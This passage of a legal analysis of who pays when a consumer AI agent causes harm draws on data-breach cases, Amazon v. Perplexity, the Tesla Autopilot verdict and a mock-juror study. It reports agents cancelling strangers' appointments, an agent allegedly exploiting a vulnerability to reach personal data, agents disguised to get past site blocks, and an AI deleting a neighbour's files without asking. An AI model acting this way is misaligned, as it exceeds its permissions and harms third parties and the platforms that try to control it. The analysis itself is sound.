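A warning could have protected the patient if it had led the user to supervise the agent. She would have to show that he would have read it and acted on it. A general notice that the agent can make mistakes would probably be inadequate if the developer knew that its agents sometimes interfere with other customers' bookings. If California is right about the undisclosed incidents, the public could not have worked out the risk.

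A specific warning would help the developer by making the user look more careless for ignoring it. A jury might then move part of the developer's share to the user, who is less likely to be able to pay. But the warning wouldn't remove the developer's liability. Under the Restatement (Third), a maker that could reasonably have designed a danger out of its product can't warn about it instead. The warning would also be evidence that the developer had foreseen the danger.

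### When the model and framework makers are strangers

So far, the agent developer in the clinic example has been a single company. If the user had connected a model to a separate framework himself, as Andrew did for his gym bookings, each developer could blame the other. The framework developer would say the model generated the cancellation, and the model developer would say the framework sent it without anyone's approval.

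Both arguments would be correct, but neither is a defence. The cancellation needed a model to propose it and a framework to send it. If either developer could have stopped it by taking reasonable care, its failure to do so was a factual cause.

To divide the fault between the model and the framework, a court could ask an expert to run the same model in several frameworks and several models in the same framework, all on a copy of the clinic's website. If the model cancelled strangers' appointments in every framework, most of the fault would seem to lie in its training. If every model did so in OpenClaw but not in frameworks that ask for approval, OpenClaw's defaults would look like the problem. Aikido tested only one model in one framework, so its results can't separate the model's effect from the framework's.

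Control also matters. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse to serve a framework it considers unsafe, much as Anthropic cut its subscribers off from OpenClaw over costs. OpenClaw's developers can change the default settings for new users but can't force existing users to update.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and thereby caused the product's defect. A model that tends to ignore other people's permissions might be a defective component. If the model is sound but the framework gives it too much freedom, a model developer that had no part in building the framework would have a good defence.

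A framework maker might have to warn about a danger that comes from someone else's model. In *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had supplied ship equipment that needed asbestos parts, which the Navy added later. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that the manufacturer has reason to know will make the finished product dangerous, and if it has no reason to think users will realise this. The comparison is close because OpenClaw can't do anything without a model, but the decision applies only to maritime cases. Strict liability may not apply to a free project because it generally covers commercial sellers. The European Union's new product-liability rules also exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

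One of the two may also be unable to pay the patient. Suppose the jury divides the developer's 30% equally between the model developer and a volunteer who maintains the framework, and neither the volunteer nor the user has any money. The joint and several rows of the table reallocate the unpaid shares in proportion to fault.

| Who made the agent | Rule | Patient collects | Solvent developer pays | Platform pays |
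| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company, 30% at fault | Several liability | $80,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Two strangers, 15% each | Several liability | $65,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| One company, 30% at fault | Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $37,500 | $62,500 |
| Two strangers, 15% each | Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $23,077 | $76,923 |

Under several liability, the patient loses another $15,000 because the agent came from two developers instead of one. Under joint and several liability, she loses nothing, but the platform pays $14,423 more than it would if one company had made the whole agent. The platform can't avoid this in advance, because the clinic can't choose which agents its patients use and has no contract with the agents' developers.

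## The platform's share: data breaches and the agent at the door

All of these figures apply only if the platform owes the patient something. A cheap check would have saved her appointment, but that may not be enough to make the platform liable. American courts have disagreed for years about whether a business must compensate people when somebody else breaks into its computers. Most of the decisions concern stolen personal data.

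### *Dittman v. UPMC*

Employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) sued it in 2014 after thieves stole the social security numbers, bank details and other records of all 62,000 current and former staff. UPMC had required employees to provide this information. The employees alleged that UPMC had not properly encrypted the data or set up adequate firewalls and login checks, and that the thieves had used the data to file fraudulent tax returns.

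Two lower courts rejected the negligence claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and thought there was no accepted standard of care for protecting data. The judge also reasoned that companies already had an incentive to protect their data, that better security might not stop a breach, and that a hacked company is itself a victim.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived the claim in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). The lower courts had asked whether to create a new duty, but Justice Baer applied an existing one, which requires anyone whose conduct creates a risk to take reasonable care to protect others from it. UPMC had allegedly created such a risk by storing the data on an internet-connected system without adequate security. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) called this the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise such a duty. The court decided only that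 the suit could go ahead and did not find that UPMC had been careless.

The clinic patient could argue that the platform created a similar risk when it put an unguarded cancellation function online. The platform would reply that *Dittman* concerned an employer and confidential data. Those differences are real, but the court's reasoning about risky conduct doesn't depend on employment. That reasoning also applies to the software supplier, which wrote the function, even though it never dealt with the patient.

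### *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*

Seven months before *Dittman*, in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a different breach. According to Judge Hamilton's opinion, hackers got into the computers of Schnucks, a Midwestern grocery chain, in late 2012 and stole the data of about 2.4 million payment cards.

The claimants were banks that had issued the cards. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they wanted compensation for refunding fraudulent charges, staff time spent on the problem, and lost interest and fees. These losses were purely financial.

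The Seventh Circuit predicted that the courts of Illinois and Missouri would reject the claim. Merchants, card processors, banks and card networks had already divided the cost of data breaches among themselves by contract. The banks objected that they had no contract with Schnucks itself. CU Times' *Data breach* (2018) quotes the court's answer: "what matters is not the details of the remedies but their existence."

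The court also relied on *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools*, according to Midpage's *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Incorporated* (2018). In *Cooney*, decided in 2010, a mailing had disclosed the personal information of more than 1,700 former school employees, and an Illinois appeals court declined to recognise a duty to safeguard it. Illinois later passed a law requiring reasonable data security, and in *Flores v. Aon* (2023) an Illinois appeals court accepted that a company could owe such a duty. The Seventh Circuit's prediction is therefore a weaker guide to Illinois law than it was in 2018.

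### What financial loss changes

The opposite results in *Dittman* and *Schnuck* can be partly reconciled. The banks in *Schnuck* had joined a payment system with its own reimbursement rules, while the UPMC employees in *Dittman* had no comparable scheme. Under *Dittman*, Pennsylvania allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract.

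The clinic patient whose illness gets worse avoids this problem, but she still has to establish the duty.

The difference matters more if she stays well but loses a contract worth $100,000. A Pennsylvania court could let her sue the clinic for negligence. A court that followed *Schnuck* might first ask whether her agreement with the clinic already gave her a remedy. If the booking terms promise only a replacement appointment, even that could defeat her claim under the strictest reading of *Schnuck*. But *Schnuck* concerned businesses in a commercial payment network, and a court could reasonably treat a patient who clicked "accept" differently.

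### The intruder's crime as a superseding cause

A platform that owes a duty can still argue that the intruder's crime was a superseding cause. UPMC made this argument, claiming that the thieves had created the danger and that it had merely possessed its employees' data.

Baer answered with section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a later crime relieves a careless party of liability unless that party should have realised that its carelessness might create an opportunity for crime and that somebody might take it. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Ford v. Jeffries*, a dilapidated property caught fire and damaged the one next door. The court held that the owner could be liable even if someone else had set the fire, because the state of the property had created the opportunity. Likewise, data theft was one of the risks that made UPMC's alleged lack of security careless.

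UPMC also argued, correctly, that a crime isn't foreseeable just because someone could have imagined it. That argument would help a platform whose attacker used a method no one had seen before, but it wouldn't much help one with a missing authorisation check, which security experts had publicly ranked first among API risks. The court let the employees' claim proceed even though they had not alleged that UPMC knew of any specific threat.

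A landlord is a better comparison for the platform. In *Feld v. Merriam*, the Pennsylvania court held that a landlord has no general duty to protect tenants from criminals, because the risk comes from "an unpredictable independent agent". The court contrasted that risk with a known physical defect that the landlord refuses to repair. The missing check looks more like the defect, since it is part of the platform's own system and no patient can repair it. But the clinic and the supplier may not have known about it.

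### An intruder with no criminal purpose

A consumer's agent can't commit a crime, and a user who asks for an early appointment usually doesn't intend to commit one, so section 448 doesn't fit the clinic example. The platform would have to rely on section 447, the rule for careless acts, which is less favourable to it. Under that rule, someone else's later carelessness is not a superseding cause if the platform should have expected it, or if a reasonable person would not find it highly extraordinary.

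The patient can answer that the platform needed an authorisation check even if every customer was honest, because without one a customer could cancel a stranger's appointment by mistyping a booking number.

Because the platform kept running the system, a court would look at what it should have known when the agent arrived. Official advice in August 2026 had already told online services to expect agents to find weaknesses. The platform could still say that leaving out the check might have seemed reasonable when the supplier wrote the system, since before agents, few patients would have looked for a way to cancel other people's appointments.

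### Section 14 and the wrongdoer's share

The intruder's state of mind also affects how much the platform pays. A party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort is jointly and severally liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own, under section 14 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability.

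The rule deals with a problem under several liability. A jury that compares a careless business with a deliberate criminal will usually put most of the fault on the criminal, who often has no money or has never been caught. The business would then pay very little for harm it had a duty to prevent.

The table applies section 14 to a patient with a $100,000 loss in a state that otherwise uses several liability. The percentages are invented.

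| Who caused the cancellation | Jury's split | Platform owes without section 14 | Platform owes with section 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hacker who wanted to harm patients | Hacker 80%, platform 20% | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| An agent whose user asked for an early appointment | User 20%, developer 30%, platform 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| An agent whose user told it to remove a stranger | User 40%, developer 20%, platform 40% | $40,000 | $80,000 |

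With section 14, the platform owes twice as much after the hacker's attack as after the agent's ordinary booking, even though the flaw and the patient's loss are the same. But the patient needs less help in the booking case, because the agent developer can probably pay its 30% and only the user's $20,000 is likely to go uncollected.

The last row assumes that telling an agent to remove a stranger is an intentional tort, such as deliberate interference with the patient's contract with the clinic. In tort law, a person intends harm if he wants it or knows that it is substantially certain to happen. The ordinary user neither wants the cancellation nor knows about it. Even if the agent wrote exactly what it was about to do, that doesn't show what the user intended.

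Not all states follow section 14. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), Tennessee's Supreme Court refused to let a psychiatrist reduce his liability by comparing his negligence with a psychiatric patient's attack on a nurse. But in California's *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), the jury put 75% of the fault on a man who attacked a customer outside a bar and 20% on the bar, and the bar owed only 20% of the damages for pain and other non-economic harm. California keeps joint and several liability for economic damages, though. The clinic patient's loss consists of treatment costs and lost wages, so in California she could collect all of it from the platform without section 14.

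### A breach reported in Spain

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, is investigating a breach much like the gym incident. Townsend (2026) wrote in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that an AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data.

An investigation doesn't mean the organisation broke the law. The AEPD received 919 breach notifications in July 2026 (AEPD, 2026), and its *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) explains that reporting a breach doesn't necessarily lead to formal proceedings.

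The organisation's duties come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, given the available technology and its cost. This test is close to the Learned Hand comparison. Article 33 generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. Under Article 82, people who suffer damage from a violation can claim compensation, and the organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

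The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2023 that Bulgaria's tax agency could not escape liability for a data breach merely because outsiders had committed the theft. Hackers had published the agency's data about millions of people, and one of those people sued. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate.

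The GDPR also helps the clinic patient because it counts "accidental or unlawful" loss or alteration of personal data as a personal data breach, even if the intruder had no criminal purpose. Deleting her appointment from the clinic's records would probably qualify. In Europe, she would have to prove a violation, her damage and the link between them, but the clinic would have to show that its security was appropriate, whereas an American patient would usually have to prove that it was careless.

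Much in the Spanish case could depend on whose login the agent used. If the login was stolen, the organisation could say it faced an ordinary intruder. If a customer had lent the agent his own login, the organisation would have to explain why any customer could reach other people's data.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon had tried to keep an agent out of its store altogether. Before Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the store. When Perplexity released Comet in 2025, the browser's requests did not carry a label that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it.

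Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the judge issued an injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The injunction relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company had kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

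On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) rests on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

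Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then went back to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That accusation could matter because Smith left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself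 had accessed Amazon.

### When only the user has consented

The agent developer in the clinic example would probably quote this ruling and argue that the user cancelled the appointment, using the agent as a tool. If a jury accepted that argument, it might move much of the developer's 30% share to the user.

The ruling doesn't support that step. Smith wrote that the court was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in "other contexts, including tort claims". The rule of lenity has no role in a negligence case. The court was considering who had entered a computer, whereas liability for negligence depends on who failed to take care, which can be several people. For example, a manufacturer can be liable for a car's bad brakes even though someone else was driving.

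The user can let an agent use his login and put his own appointments at risk, but he can't accept a risk on behalf of another patient. His permission therefore gives neither him nor the developer a defence against a claim by that patient.

If the clinic's terms banned agents and the user ignored them, whether he was careless towards the patient would depend on the reason for the ban. Amazon has complained about security, but also about agents bypassing its personalised shopping pages. Breaking a rule meant to protect a shop's sales methods is weak evidence of danger to other customers. If the clinic had warned that agents had deleted patients' bookings, ignoring the warning would be strong evidence of carelessness.

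A developer that disguises its agent to get past a block is in a worse position, because it knows the platform has refused access and makes it harder for the platform to monitor the agent. Amazon and Perplexity dispute whether Perplexity did this after Amazon first blocked Comet.

The ruling may also leave users more exposed to lawsuits. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

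### Whether a ban replaces a repair

Platforms can also block agents by technical means. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and used a popup to tell customers who used it to shop that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to.

An effective ban on agents could weaken a platform's reason to fix its flaws. Suppose the missing check at the clinic creates an expected loss of $1,000, with $900 from agents and $100 from people, and adding the check costs $500. If a ban keeps out a third of the agents, $700 of expected loss remains, and the clinic should still add the check. If the ban keeps out two-thirds, only $400 remains, and the clinic could argue that the check is no longer worth its cost under the Learned Hand test. The clinic could make this argument once the ban prevents about 56% of the agents' expected harm.

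A ban on agents may be hard to enforce, because an agent that runs in the user's own browser with the user's own login can look just like the user. Amazon says that Muse also doesn't identify itself. A court should therefore credit the clinic only for the harm its ban prevents, which may be almost none if the ban is just a sentence in the terms of service.

The argument is even weaker for the software supplier. If 100 clinics use its system and each has a remaining expected loss of $400, the total is $40,000, so even a repair that cost several thousand dollars would be worth making.

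A ban also has drawbacks for users. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), written before the appeal ruling, reports Frankfurt Kurnit's concern that a veto over agents could restrict consumer choice while protecting a platform's advertising revenue. Goldman accepts that websites must be able to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more power than they need. An authorisation check avoids this trade-off because it stops the harmful cancellation and still lets the agent make an ordinary booking.

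### The platform as claimant

The platform may have losses of its own. Suppose the clinic spends $20,000 investigating the incident and restoring its records, and sues the user and the agent developer for negligence. If the jury again puts 20% of the fault on the user, 30% on the developer and 50% on the platform, the clinic recovers $4,000 from the user and $6,000 from the developer. The clinic bears the other $10,000 because its system lacked the check.

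The clinic could easily recover less. It recovers nothing in states where any fault bars a claim, or in states that bar a claimant whose share reaches 50%. Its loss is also purely financial unless a court treats the damaged records as property, so the rule that protected Schnucks from the banks could defeat the clinic's claim before anyone compares fault.

The clinic can avoid these problems, at least against the user, by suing him for breach of the terms he accepted. American courts generally don't reduce contract damages for the claimant's carelessness, so if the user broke a ban on agents, the clinic might claim the full $20,000 from him. The terms might also require him to reimburse the clinic for what it pays the patient. But courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when a business uses them to pass on the cost of its own negligence, and a consumer may be unable to pay anyway.

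The agent developer usually has no contract with the clinic. To hold the developer liable through contract law, the clinic would probably have to show that the developer knowingly induced users to break their agreements. Amazon has some evidence of this because it told Perplexity to stay out, but a clinic that has never contacted the developer has no such evidence.

The clinic would also need good evidence of what the agent did. In the Perplexity case, Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. The lower court had accepted the hours Amazon's employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet as a loss under the hacking statute, but the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether those hours counted.

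A claim under that statute requires at least $5,000 of loss, which the clinic has, and the statute doesn't reduce damages for the claimant's carelessness. But the clinic would have to show that the user intentionally entered a part of its system that was off limits to him. He didn't know about the cancellation, and the clinic arguably put no appointments off limits, since its system lets any customer cancel any appointment. The missing check could therefore defeat the claim completely.

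## How juries divide fault between a user and a maker

The clinic example puts 20% of the fault on the user, 30% on the agent developer and 50% on the platform, but those figures are invented. In an American trial, a jury would usually set the percentages, and no jury appears to have done so yet for a consumer agent. The closest real verdict concerns a car with driver-assistance software. In a 2026 experiment, mock jurors divided fault for harm involving AI, and one scenario was much like the clinic example.

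### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but which the driver must constantly supervise, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran a flashing red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

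Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, claiming a defective design and inadequate warnings. They said the car lacked a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, and geofencing that would have prevented him from using Autopilot on that road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes these safeguards and argues that Tesla didn't need them. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

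Tesla blamed McGee alone. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla (2025) also argued that he had never read its warnings and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million total was about $42.6 million. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. The judgment therefore gave the victims no right to the other $86.4 million. Florida juries can assign fault to someone who is not a party to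 the case, which Victorian courts generally can't do under Part IVAA.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The judge had told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. McGee's 67% share of the fault did not reduce this sum, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Without the punitive damages, it would have owed about $43 million, less than the settlement offer.

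### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026)).

The division of fault could also determine the size of the punitive damages. Tesla says Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault, which is about $42.6 million. That cap would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap were instead three times the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and the award would stand. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its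 own share of the compensation.

Tesla argues that it should pay no punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supports Tesla and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument isn't very good, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and it could have behaved badly even if the driver behaved worse. Tesla has a better argument in *Tesla v. Banner*, where a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025 on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

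Tesla also complains that the jury heard prejudicial evidence about other accidents, Elon Musk's predictions and the company's handling of the crash data. If that evidence influenced the jury, the 33% partly reflects the jury's opinion of Tesla as a company. But the handling of the data was fair to argue about. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. The clinic patient would depend on the agent developer's logs much as the victims depended on Tesla's data.

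### From a driver to the user of an agent

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may not work on juries. Agent developers should take some notice, because the jury put a third of the fault on Tesla even though the driver, McGee, was extremely careless and admitted it.

The three missing safeguards also have rough equivalents in an agent. A developer could keep its agent off websites it can't handle safely, check that the user is paying attention before an important step, or block a harmful action outright. Some of Tesla's defences would be weaker for an agent's developer. Florida courts judge a design by what was feasible when the maker built the product, and the Chamber says the missing features were not standard in 2019. By 2026, some agents asked for approval or had a second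 model review their actions. The Chamber also warns that a car that brakes for imaginary hazards may cause a rear-end collision. When an agent stops unnecessarily, its user usually only has to click once more.

The user's share is much less likely to carry over. McGee could have seen the stop sign by looking up, and every driver knows the danger of not looking. The clinic user asked for an early appointment and could not see the instruction that cancelled someone else's. His position would be more like McGee's if he had turned off the agent's approval requests and ignored a warning about other patients' bookings.

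If a jury copied the Miami split anyway, giving the platform 50% of the fault and dividing the rest 67 to 33 between the user and the developer, the user would bear 33.5% and the developer 16.5%. If the user had no money and the state used several liability, the patient would collect $66,500, compared with $80,000 under the split assumed so far.

The Miami jury had no careless third party to consider. The Tahoe was parked off the road, and nobody had left out a safety feature that would have protected the people next to it. The verdict therefore doesn't show how much of a platform's 50% would come out of the user's share and how much out of the developer's.

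### An experiment with mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, which gave 398 records. In every scenario a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the "deployer", the company that had developed and deployed it.

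| Scenario | What happened | Records that blamed the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings, and a scammer used one to get a ransom from her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning and followed a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished book, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
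| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

The last scenario is most like the clinic. The restaurant owner gave the AI the password to a server he shared with his neighbour, without mentioning that the neighbour's data was on it. The server was full, so the AI deleted old files without asking. But in this scenario the victim was careless too. The neighbour managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels.

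After some training in a simplified version of the negligence test, the participants went through three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system couldn't legally bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns percentages into money, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

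In the first phase, 36% of participants (69 of 190, after excluding those who failed attention checks) assigned the AI some fault in at least one of their two scenarios. They assigned it fault in 97 of 389 records (25%). Participants blamed the AI much more often in the two scenarios where the deployer had helped cause the harm.

One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and did not separately blame the company that made it. Another gave the AI 35%, but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. People who thought the AI systems they use every day could plan or feel pain assigned the AI hardly any more fault than others (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero), so a developer's lawyer would learn little about how potential jurors would assign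 fault by asking them whether chatbots have feelings.

### Where the AI's share goes

The second phase matters most for a real trial because a verdict form can't include the AI. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of fault passes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They found leakage in 73% or 27% of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on what they compared the new percentages with.

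For example, three participants began with the same split for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then had to reassign the AI's 15%.

| Participant's second split | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage if the deployer should absorb everything | Leakage if all shares should grow in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
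| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should take on the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee. On that assumption, 71 of the 97 records leaked: 31 to the user only, 23 to the victim only and 17 to both. The researchers ignored changes of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

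The 27% figure assumes only that everyone's share should grow in proportion, which is how American courts usually deal with a party who can't pay. Here 26 of 95 records leaked: 13 to the user, ten to the victim and three to both. (Two participants' records drop out because they had given the AI all of the blame, which leaves no proportions to scale up.)

The lower figure is better evidence of a problem. The higher one includes the second participant above, who only kept the remaining parties' shares in the same proportion. That would be a problem if the law held developers liable for their agents as it holds employers liable for their employees, but no court appears to have gone that far. Both figures also exclude records in which the AI received no blame. Across all 389 records, leakage occurred in 18% on the first measure and 7% on the second. Some of that leakage could be participants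 changing their minds, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no group that simply divided the fault again.

How the jury divides fault matters a great deal to the clinic patient. Suppose a juror initially assigns 16% of the fault to the user, 24% to the developer, 40% to the platform and 20% to the agent. The next table shows the possible results under several liability if the user has no money.

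| What the juror does with the agent's 20% | User | Developer | Platform | Patient collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives it to the developer | 16% | 44% | 40% | $84,000 |
| Scales everyone up in proportion | 20% | 30% | 50% | $80,000 |
| Gives it to the platform | 16% | 24% | 60% | $84,000 |
| Gives it to the user | 36% | 24% | 40% | $64,000 |

The patient loses $20,000 if the juror assigns the agent's share of the fault to the user instead of the developer. She loses nothing if the juror assigns it to the platform, although the platform has good reason to object.

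### When jurors know what their findings cost

Under some rules, one percentage point of fault can change the whole award, which Nguyen and colleagues call a cliff. They tested four such rules: joint and several liability for any defendant at fault, joint and several liability for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault, contributory negligence, and a bar on recovery by victims with 50% or more of the fault. A comparison group learned only rules without a cliff. The researchers expected participants to adjust their findings to help the victim.

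Participants crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 records (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. Nine of the ten crossings helped the victim. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The individual cases are a bit less reassuring. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% after learning about the 51% rule, and gave as the reason a promise by the deployer to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the scenario. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". None of the participants who explained why they moved a share of fault across a threshold mentioned the money.

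There is reason to expect real juries to do this more often. Participants could cross a legal threshold only if their first answer put them on the wrong side of it, and many first answers were far from any threshold. In the group that learned about contributory negligence, only 14 of 58 records began with the victim between 1% and 20% at fault, the range in which Nguyen and colleagues thought a change likely. They also cite a study of actual verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where that would bar the claim than in states where it wouldn't. That study couldn't establish that the bar caused the difference.

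The participants also differed from a typical jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test of arithmetic and comprehension, and many others dropped out at the test. They read a paragraph instead of hearing witnesses, and they decided alone, whereas a real juror who notices the threshold can point it out to the others.

This could matter in the clinic example, where the platform's share is 50%. In a state with a 51% threshold, moving one point from the user to the platform would let the patient collect the full $100,000 from the platform. The 51% rule had the largest estimated effect in the experiment, at 6.8 points, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 14.9, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large.

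### The proposed exception

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception for states that otherwise use several liability. Parties who carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and together caused an unintended, indivisible harm would be jointly and severally liable. The victim would no longer lose money when jurors shifted blame from the AI to a user who can't pay. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for hazardous waste cases.

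As worded, the exception covers deployers and users but not a platform that did neither. If the platform stays under several liability, the clinic's $100,000 divides like this when the user has no money:

| Rule | Patient collects | Developer pays | Platform pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability for all | $80,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Exception for AI deployers and users | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
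| Joint and several liability for all | $100,000 | $37,500 | $62,500 |

The developer pays the user's whole $20,000 under the exception, though the platform was more at fault. This could be justified because the developer chose to supply the user with an agent, while the platform may not have wanted agents at all. Nguyen and colleagues don't make this argument because their scenarios have no platform.

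The most obvious objection to the exception is that it could be very unfair to a party with a small share. One participant originally put all the fault for the fake kidnapping on the user, but after learning about joint and several liability gave 10% to the victim, 10% to the deployer and 80% to the user. If the user had no money, the deployer would owe $90,000 for its 10% share. The researchers had designed that scenario so that nothing connected the deployer's product to the scam.

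Such changes were rare. In 58 records, participants had assigned the deployer 0% of the fault before learning about this rule, and they raised its share in two of them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in order to reach a rich defendant. That seems right for most jurors, but 58 records from two scenarios are a small sample, and a company may still face jurors who are exceptions.

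A more general defence of joint and several liability is that a small percentage doesn't always mean a small mistake, because the percentages compare the parties with each other. A developer that skips an obvious test might get 40% of the fault alongside a mildly careless user and 10% alongside a reckless one, for the same mistake. In both cases the harm would not have happened without that mistake. This defence works well for the clinic patient, who did nothing wrong, but less well for the man who managed the shared server, because he could reasonably bear part of any shortfall himself.

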